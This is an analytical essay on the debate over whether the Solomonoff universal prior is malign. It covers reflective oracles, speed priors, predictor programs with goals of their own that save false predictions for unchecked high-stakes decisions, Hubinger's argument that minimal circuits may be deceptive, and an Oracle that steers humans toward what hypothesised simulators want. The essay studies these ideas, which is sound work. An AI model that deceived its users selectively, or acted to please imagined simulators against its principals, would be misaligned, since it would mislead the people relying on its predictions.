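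No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but Leike and colleagues show that one such oracle is limit computable, meaning a program can print guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. At stage k of their program, each candidate is a set of answers to the first k questions, with every probability a multiple of 2^−k. The program runs the machines in those questions for k steps, rejects any candidate that already breaks a rule, and tries to extend a surviving one to stage k + 1. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another candidate. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the program revises each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge. The number of candidates grows quickly, from 9³ = 729 at stage 3 to about 10^30 at stage 10.

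This search handles the world that does the opposite of the prediction better than the nested approximations in the table do. It looks for answers that are consistent with each other instead of passing a guess from one level to the next, so for that world it rejects every answer except 1/2 once k is large enough. So whether small errors change the outcome depends partly on the method of approximation.

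However, the search doesn't give simulators the oracle. Its guesses have no guarantee of accuracy, so simulators who use it have the same problem as anyone who runs a dovetailer to approximate M. The defender of the malign prior argument cited reflective oracles as a way to reason about priors that contain themselves, and took Christiano's part in inventing them as a sign that he had seen the difficulty. Reflective oracles show that an exact loop is logically possible, but in a different prior from M. M's programs have no oracle, and the loop's existence doesn't show that computable worlds behave as if they had one.

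### Can a message get through?

Another commenter argued that simulators with a reflective oracle could probably send only essentially random bits through the prior. He compared a world that can predict the prior's output to a time traveller who kills their own grandfather, because the world can see its own future and then do something else. A consistent oracle would show the grandchild alive half the time and dead the other half, which conveys no information.

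The defender answered that a fact can pass through if it is the same at every level and does not depend on anything paradoxical. The sceptic replied that simulators must consult the oracle to decide what to write, so their message depends on its answers. If they try to contradict those answers, they produce noise. If they try to cooperate, there may be many fixed points, and nobody can tell which one the oracle will return.

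The defender then noted that if there are 2^100 possible actions and only two fixed points, knowing the fixed points provides 99 of the 100 bits needed to specify the action. The sceptic said that an oracle can narrow down people's actions only to the extent that they ignore it. The defender pointed out that equilibria often narrow down what players do even though each player's move depends on the other's, and the sceptic conceded this.

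The concession was correct, because a prediction can be informative even when the world reacts to it. For example, a world might print a 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise do the opposite of what an oracle predicts when asked whether a 1 is more likely than not. The world prints a 1 at least 80% of the time whatever the oracle answers, so the answer must be yes, and the probability of a 1 is then exactly 80%. The result is noise when a world is built to defeat the prediction, but simulators have no reason to do that because they want the user to believe what they print.

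But the defender's count doesn't show that the simulators succeed in influencing the user. If the inhabitants of a world print whatever 100-bit string the oracle predicts, all 2^100 strings are fixed points, and the simulators control none of the bits. To reduce the fixed points to two, the simulators need a plan of their own. Suppose they print one particular string if the oracle predicts that the user will probably act on it, and otherwise print the ordinary continuation. The user acts on the string only if it is likely to appear. In one fixed point, the simulators send the string and the user acts on it. In another, neither happens. There is also a fixed point in which the oracle randomizes. Only two of the 2^100 strings can appear with certainty, but the one bit that remains open determines whether the simulators have any influence at all.

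The simulators could remove that uncertainty by printing the string regardless of the oracle's answer, but they would then have to decide without its help whether the effort was worthwhile and which string to print. The sceptic said the dispute needed a proper mathematical model, which he expected to be hard to build because the situation is so unrealistic. He thought any model in which such a message got through would probably need heroic assumptions.

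### Players who predict each other

Game theorists have studied a related problem since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them during a repeated game. If each player's beliefs give the others' actual strategies positive probability, which they called a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players with beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues give a small example of such a class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a set time or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. If the strategy of copying the opponent's last move is added, the class no longer contains all of the best strategies.

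Their solution uses the strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who use a mixture over the class. Some of the resulting strategies are limit computable. By contrast, Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that Hutter's AIXI, with its ordinary universal prior, is not limit computable, although for any fixed ε, a version that comes within ε of the best result is.

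Consistent beliefs don't guarantee sensible behaviour. In one example, two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads and wins only a third of the time. Each began with a strong belief that any deviation would lead to zero reward forever, so neither experiments, and they never approach an equilibrium. Players do experiment enough if they regularly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act as if it were true. The probability that each plays within ε of the best reply then approaches 1 over time.

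Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. They provide one, and extend reflective oracles from bits to larger alphabets. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions. In their account, the oracle selects one fixed point that all the players know. This settles the choice left open by the world that obeys its prediction, but only by assuming that the players share the oracle from the start.

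*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes self-prediction further by giving agents a universal prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent. The agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Similar agents make a universe shorter to describe, so under this prior an agent's own choice is evidence about what others will do. If two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to make the same choice, and both cooperate. With a reflective oracle, the agents' predictions of each other are consistent however deeply they are nested.

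Such reasoning might help simulators and users settle on the same fixed point if it carried over to them, but the convergence theorems in this line of work are about players who watch each other's behaviour for a long time and correct their beliefs. Simulators never see a user of M do anything, so they have no data for correcting a wrong guess about which fixed point the user expects.

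## Can a computable approximation be manipulated in the same way?

Suppose program 110 on the toy machine contains simulators, who use its million silent steps to decide what to print. A user who stops every program after a thousand steps never sees their output. After the data 01, this user is certain that a 0 comes next, and the simulators cannot change that. A user who allows two million steps sees the output and, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, assigns probability 1/3 to a 1.

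A commenter under nostalgebraist's post applied the same reasoning to M, using the word "poisoned" for programs whose output simulators have chosen. Poisoned programs contribute exactly zero to any approximation we could compute, because we can't run them for long enough. Someone in a universe with far more computing power could run them, and that person's predictions would include the simulators' messages. The commenter ended up agreeing with Christiano, which they had not expected.

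The defender of the malign prior argument similarly pointed out that a prior over a finite set of programs that all halt is computable, and that the set can still include universes with clever inhabitants. So being computable doesn't make an approximation safe. It is safe from a particular program only if the user never reaches that program's output.

### How much computing is enough?

Suppose that Xu's 128-bit Game of Life universe takes 10^120 steps to reach the point where its simulators print something useful. The base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is about 399, so Levin's schedule first gives the program enough time in phase 527, the sum of 128 and 399. By then the machine may have taken 10^159 steps. A computer that takes 10^18 steps a second would take about 3 × 10^35 steps in ten billion years, which is too few even to start the program.

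A commenter under Xu's post estimated the most computation that anyone in our universe could do. A computer that used each atom to check one program per Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds) until the universe ran down in 10^110 years would check roughly 2^800 programs, so it would never reach most programs longer than 800 bits. This limit wouldn't exclude Xu's simulators, because their program is only 128 bits long. If the computer instead ran Levin's schedule for 2^800 steps, that program would get about 10^202 steps, far more than it needs.

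No real user has anywhere near that much computing power. On any computer people could build, a limit on running time excludes every program that has to simulate a universe before it prints anything.

### Does a time penalty remove the problem?

A speed prior gives slow programs less weight even if the user has enough compute to run them. In Filan and colleagues' variant, each doubling of a program's running time halves its weight, a penalty of one bit. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers speed priors as a defence. The simulators have to evolve, gain control of their universe, learn its laws and simulate other universes, and all of this adds to their program's running time. If that history takes 10^120 steps, the penalty is about 399 bits.

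That penalty is about ten times the advantage of 30 to 40 bits that Xu's figures give simulators for concentrating on suitable machines and important decisions, but the ordinary program is penalized too. If it predicts the user's camera by simulating the user's universe step by step from the beginning, it may also need about 10^120 steps. One commenter on Xu's post thought that penalties for time and memory mostly defeated the argument. Another replied that such penalties affect every hypothesis, and doubted that they affect universes with simulators more than others.

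The relative penalty depends on the ratio between the two running times. If the simulators' program takes a billion times as many steps as the ordinary one, it loses 30 more bits, and if it takes a trillion times as many, it loses 40 more. Either loss would roughly cancel Xu's estimate of the simulators' advantage. A factor of a billion is quite possible, since the ratio would be that large if the simulators used a billionth of their universe's activity to simulate the user's world in full.

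The same calculation applies to the trillion copies in Wei Dai's version. If each copy takes as much computing as the whole original universe, a program that runs all of them is at least a trillion times slower, and the speed penalty cancels the 40 bits gained from having that many copies. But if the simulators copy only the user's planet, their universe might take little more computing than the user's. Xu also allows that a universe with very fast simulators could still dominate a speed prior.

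A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that simulators might live in the user's future and reuse records of the user's data. Their program would then be the ordinary one with a different pointer and a longer run. If they act after the universe has run for twice as many steps as it had by the time of the decision, the longer run adds only one bit to the time penalty. But a user can't simulate their own universe faster than it runs, so simulators in the user's future could affect M but not an approximation that works by running programs. They would also have to care about influencing a decision in their own past.

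Nostalgebraist argues that practical predictors favour programs that simulate no universe. The table compares such a shortcut with two programs that simulate universes. The lengths and running times are invented for illustration, and each simulator is 30 bits shorter than the shortcut.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Bits lost to running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user's universe, with a pointer to the camera | 500 | 10^120 | 399 | 899 |
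| the simulators' universe | 470 | 10^129 | 429 | 899 |
| a shortcut, such as a tide table for tides | 800 | 10^12 | 40 | 840 |

Under M, which ignores running time, the simulators' program has the most weight and the shortcut has very little. With the running-time penalty, the two universes have equal weight and the shortcut has a 59-bit advantage over each.

The shortcut keeps its lead only if it predicts almost as well as an exact simulation. If it loses an extra thousandth of a point on each bit of data, its lead is gone after 59,000 bits, and Xu thinks the data behind an important decision contain at least eight million. The speed prior penalizes a long history only once, while prediction errors keep adding up. With enough data and unlimited computing power, a user of a speed prior would therefore return to simulated universes. A user running programs on Levin's schedule would have to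 reach phase 899 to do so, which can take 2^899 steps. The protection therefore comes mostly from the limit on computing power, and the time penalty mainly affects which programs the user gives up.

### Erring only when it matters

A fast program could have goals without containing a universe. Commenters argued about this under Wyeth's post in 2025, after one of them proposed cut-off induction. A critic replied that the method works only because it searches a huge number of programs by brute force. Such a search might well find another learning program that is more efficient than cut-off induction and has a better prior.

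The proposer doubted this, because a general learner running some program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. The critic answered that a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than a learner. His objection has merit, because a learner doesn't need to contain a description of the world if it can work one out from the data. Suppose the shortest direct program for the data has 1,000 bits, while a 200-bit learner loses 700 bits to prediction errors before it predicts perfectly. The learner's total is 900 bits, which is 100 fewer than the direct program's, so it gets 2^100 times the weight.

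The critic asked why the winning program should generalise well, avoid predictions that influence their own outcome and have no goals of its own. The proposer relied on the bound on total loss. The critic knew about the bound but thought it didn't help, because a program with goals can also predict very well on average, stay well within the bound and choose when to make a false prediction. He offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out such programs.

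An example shows he was right about the bound. Suppose an honest program has a weight of 2^−30, a program with goals has a weight of 2^−20, and both predict a million bits perfectly. The program with goals has 1,024 times the honest program's weight. If it makes its first false prediction on the next bit, the predictor gives the true bit a probability of 1/1,025 and loses ten points. The error also rules out the program with goals. The bound allows a total loss of 30 points, and the predictor had already lost about 20 while the data ruled out all the other programs. The bound therefore allows this error but no other of its size, and one error may be enough for the program to achieve its goals.

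The critic also mentioned predictions about actions that the user is unlikely to take. If a program predicts that opening a valve would cause an explosion, the user leaves the valve closed and never finds out whether the prediction was false. The program loses no weight, so it can make false predictions of this kind any number of times. The error bound covers only predictions that the user can compare with data.

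The discussion under Xu's post reached a similar point about M itself. One reviewer argued that enough data collected before the user's first question must remove simulators' influence. The reply was that simulators can save their false predictions for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. The reviewer accepted this and concluded that the user would need suitable data on every class of decisions that a program could recognise.

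Neither side in the 2025 exchange described an actual program with goals or estimated its length, so they left open whether such a program would have more weight than competing programs that don't manipulate their predictions. Another participant added that real programs can do more than print predictions and might try to exploit the hardware they run on.

### Predictors that waste no computation

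The defender in the 2024 discussion accepted that a predictor with no wasted computation would be safe from such programs. Cut-off induction falls far short of this standard. If it runs all 30-bit programs, a single program that predicted as well as all of them combined would be about a billion times as efficient.

One commenter on Xu's post argued that users who find and run a program much smarter than themselves are making terrible use of their resources. Deleting the program would only make their predictions worse, the commenter said, so they need a better prediction method. A reviewer replied that simulators can influence a predictor that doesn't run them. The predictor may instead reason about what they would do, which need not waste resources.

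Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) challenges the idea that efficiency brings safety. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and a minimal circuit is the smallest one that performs a given task. As Xu summarises the argument, even a very fast program can run other programs that are slower than necessary. For example, a program might classify images quickly by searching for a neural network and then using it on every image. Searching for a faster network could take so long that the whole program becomes slower.

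Suppose there are 1,000 images to classify. A search of one million steps finds a network that needs 100 steps per image, for a total of 1.1 million steps. A search of two million steps finds a network that needs only 50 per image, for a total of 2.05 million. The program with the lower total therefore uses the slower network, which takes 50 more steps per image than necessary. In principle, that network could use the extra steps to pursue goals of its own. The argument doesn't show that this is likely, but a user can't infer from a program's overall speed that every part of it is efficient.

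### Arguments that do not need the universal prior

All these defences assume that the user runs programs. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces the universal prior with ordinary reasoning about simulations. He imagines an AI called the Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction of what people will observe. Humans in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of their decision in ten years' time if they go to war, and if they accept the aliens' demands instead.

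By ordinary reasoning, war is more likely to please the president than giving in. But the Oracle also reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations would take little computation, so there could be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. Whoever runs these simulations probably wants to influence the real Oracles. The Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values. It concludes that the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show it a satisfied president only if the humans give in. It therefore predicts that giving in will please the president, and the humans follow its advice.

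Matolcsi calls the uncomputability of Solomonoff's method "basically irrelevant" to this argument. The simulators can live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations, and the Oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what exists. Nostalgebraist's question of how beings inside a program could search for users of M doesn't arise, because nobody in the story uses M. A limit on running time doesn't prevent the manipulation either, because the Oracle never runs the simulators' universe and can reach its conclusion in a few lines of reasoning.

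But the argument now depends on guesses about how many simulations exist and what their owners want. One critic objected that the simulation hypothesis fits every observation, so nobody can infer the simulators' values from it. Matolcsi expected a superintelligent AI to learn at least something about their distribution, perhaps by running its own simulations. He also argued that all simulators share an interest in the user handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it. Wyeth, who had not yet changed his mind about Christiano's argument, thought both versions were too informal to trust, but he credited Matolcsi with making clear that none of the important steps rests on a reliable calculation.

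Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for probabilities. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real decision matters a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. Someone who cares about the total consequences should therefore act as if they were in the real situation. The Oracle can't do this for the humans, because they asked it only what they were likely to observe. A commenter suggested building the Oracle to aim for accuracy only for its makers in the real universe.

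A reviewer commenting on Xu's post also denies that the problem comes from M's odd notion of simplicity. The reviewer says three conditions are enough to create it: the reasoner prefers simple explanations, it can work out which civilisations simple universes tend to produce, and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. The reviewer calls a reasoner that meets the third condition "cartesian". Such a reasoner needs a pointer from the world to its own sensors, and hypotheses with simulators gain their advantage by shortening that pointer. Since none of the conditions concerns running time, the reviewer expects speed priors and neural networks to have the same weakness.

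The reviewer illustrates this with a highly intelligent being that seven wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It concludes that the best explanation is that it is in a simulation, since simulators would have a reason to simulate the one being whose decisions matter, and it sets out to please the simulators. A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of such an argument. The reviewer replied that this was because nobody yet understands the subject, and that we might feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants. No such science exists, and the reviewer presents the case as an informal picture that still needs formal analysis.

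*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* likewise extends the problem to convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, if they are large enough to simulate the Game of Life. One possible solution is a prior that already accounts for its user being a predictor, so that simulators gain nothing by knowing this. Civilisations could respond by building many such predictors and feeding them data that a real user might see. The user would then have to consider that it might be one of them.

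### When the manipulators are potential victims

In Christiano's argument, the simulators are computable but the user's prior is not. Nostalgebraist compared the simulators to conniving mortals and the users to innocent angels. He argued that this difference disappears if users are computable too. Everyone then lives inside some program and is trying to work out which one, so a civilisation that manipulates others helps to create a world in which others manipulate it. Manipulation also takes resources. Civilisations that notice this could all decide to leave each other alone.

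Suppose a civilisation gains 3 by manipulating another, uses up 1 in doing so, and loses 5 if it is manipulated itself. A civilisation that treats everyone else's choice as fixed has a net gain of 2 from manipulating, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, each ends up with −3, whereas each would have 0 if nobody manipulated. The civilisations nostalgebraist describes expect others in the same position to reason as they do, so they see a choice between −3 and 0 and don't manipulate.

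Xu had described a different way to reach a peaceful outcome. If everyone fears that the prior is malign, nobody uses it, and simulators have nothing to gain by influencing it. In nostalgebraist's version, people can keep using the prior because they trust each other not to interfere. Xu points out that the symmetry breaks if the inhabitants of some universes don't see the danger or can't coordinate. For example, a civilisation with enormous computing power might start using a close approximation to make decisions as soon as somebody thought of doing so.

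The commenter who discussed this with nostalgebraist agreed that manipulation might be rare but expected naive users to remain exposed. In the commenter's view, a reasoner can be manipulated even without an uncomputable prior if it asks which universe it is probably in and acts on the answer without considering that someone may have arranged it. The commenter blamed causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be following, which gives its users a reason to ignore blackmail. Whole worlds of powerful beings might never have learned to reason this way. The commenter thought many humans would also obey simulators who threatened them. But simulators would threaten only people whose decisions have large consequences, and who are clever enough to think of the threat but not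 clever enough to ignore it.

I don't think nostalgebraist's argument can accommodate this reply, because civilisations could agree to manipulate only naive users. In the example, the manipulators would gain 2 from each victim, and the other sophisticated civilisations would lose nothing. Those civilisations would have a reason to object only if they feared that they were still naive, or cared about what the policy would have done to them when they were naive.

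Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about how badly causal decision theory would fare. One argued that agents using it make no deals with distant universes, and that experience would correct a mistaken belief about being in a simulation. Another replied that a civilisation could promise to simulate such an agent trillions of times and reward every copy that obeyed. An agent that believed this would expect to be one of the copies and would obey for purely causal reasons. It would discover the deception when the promise was broken, but perhaps only after it had done something irreversible. Threats can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the simulators would have carried them out.

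A user can also make manipulation harder. Xu suggests choosing the universal machine at random, using very precise historical data. Simulators would have to reproduce that history to learn which machine the user had chosen, and otherwise they would lose much of the anthropic update. The defence fails if some simulators can reproduce the history easily, or if simulators in different universes can coordinate to cover all possible machines.

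### How much does it matter?

Charlie Steiner accepted the argument but called the problem minor in his August 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* A commenter under Matolcsi's post cited Steiner's post to support the claim that users could greatly weaken the effect by copying their predictor. Suppose a pointer to one particular predictor takes 60 bits. If the user builds 2^40 copies, about a trillion, and gives them all the same data, the programs that point to them together have as much weight as one program with a 20-bit pointer. This reverses Wei Dai's trillion-copies argument, because here the user makes the copies. It reduces the simulators' advantage in locating the user, but only if the user has the resources to make the copies.

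Matolcsi concedes that this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term, because truthful Oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. The commenter who warned about naive users agrees that the argument has little practical relevance. It applies to designs in which someone writes a separate module to work out which universe the system is in, and AI development doesn't seem to be heading that way. An AI with a good decision theory could also disregard universes that contain manipulators, as people can.

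The defender of the malign prior argument thought the argument was still relevant as an extreme case of a common problem, in which a badly chosen prior leads to unexpected behaviour. His example was a program that plans by tree search and uses a learned estimate of how good each position is. If the prior on that estimate is too weak, the program may learn to overvalue something that is merely useful, such as money. It will then consider only plans that involve getting a lot of money, even though its stated goal is correct and doesn't mention money.
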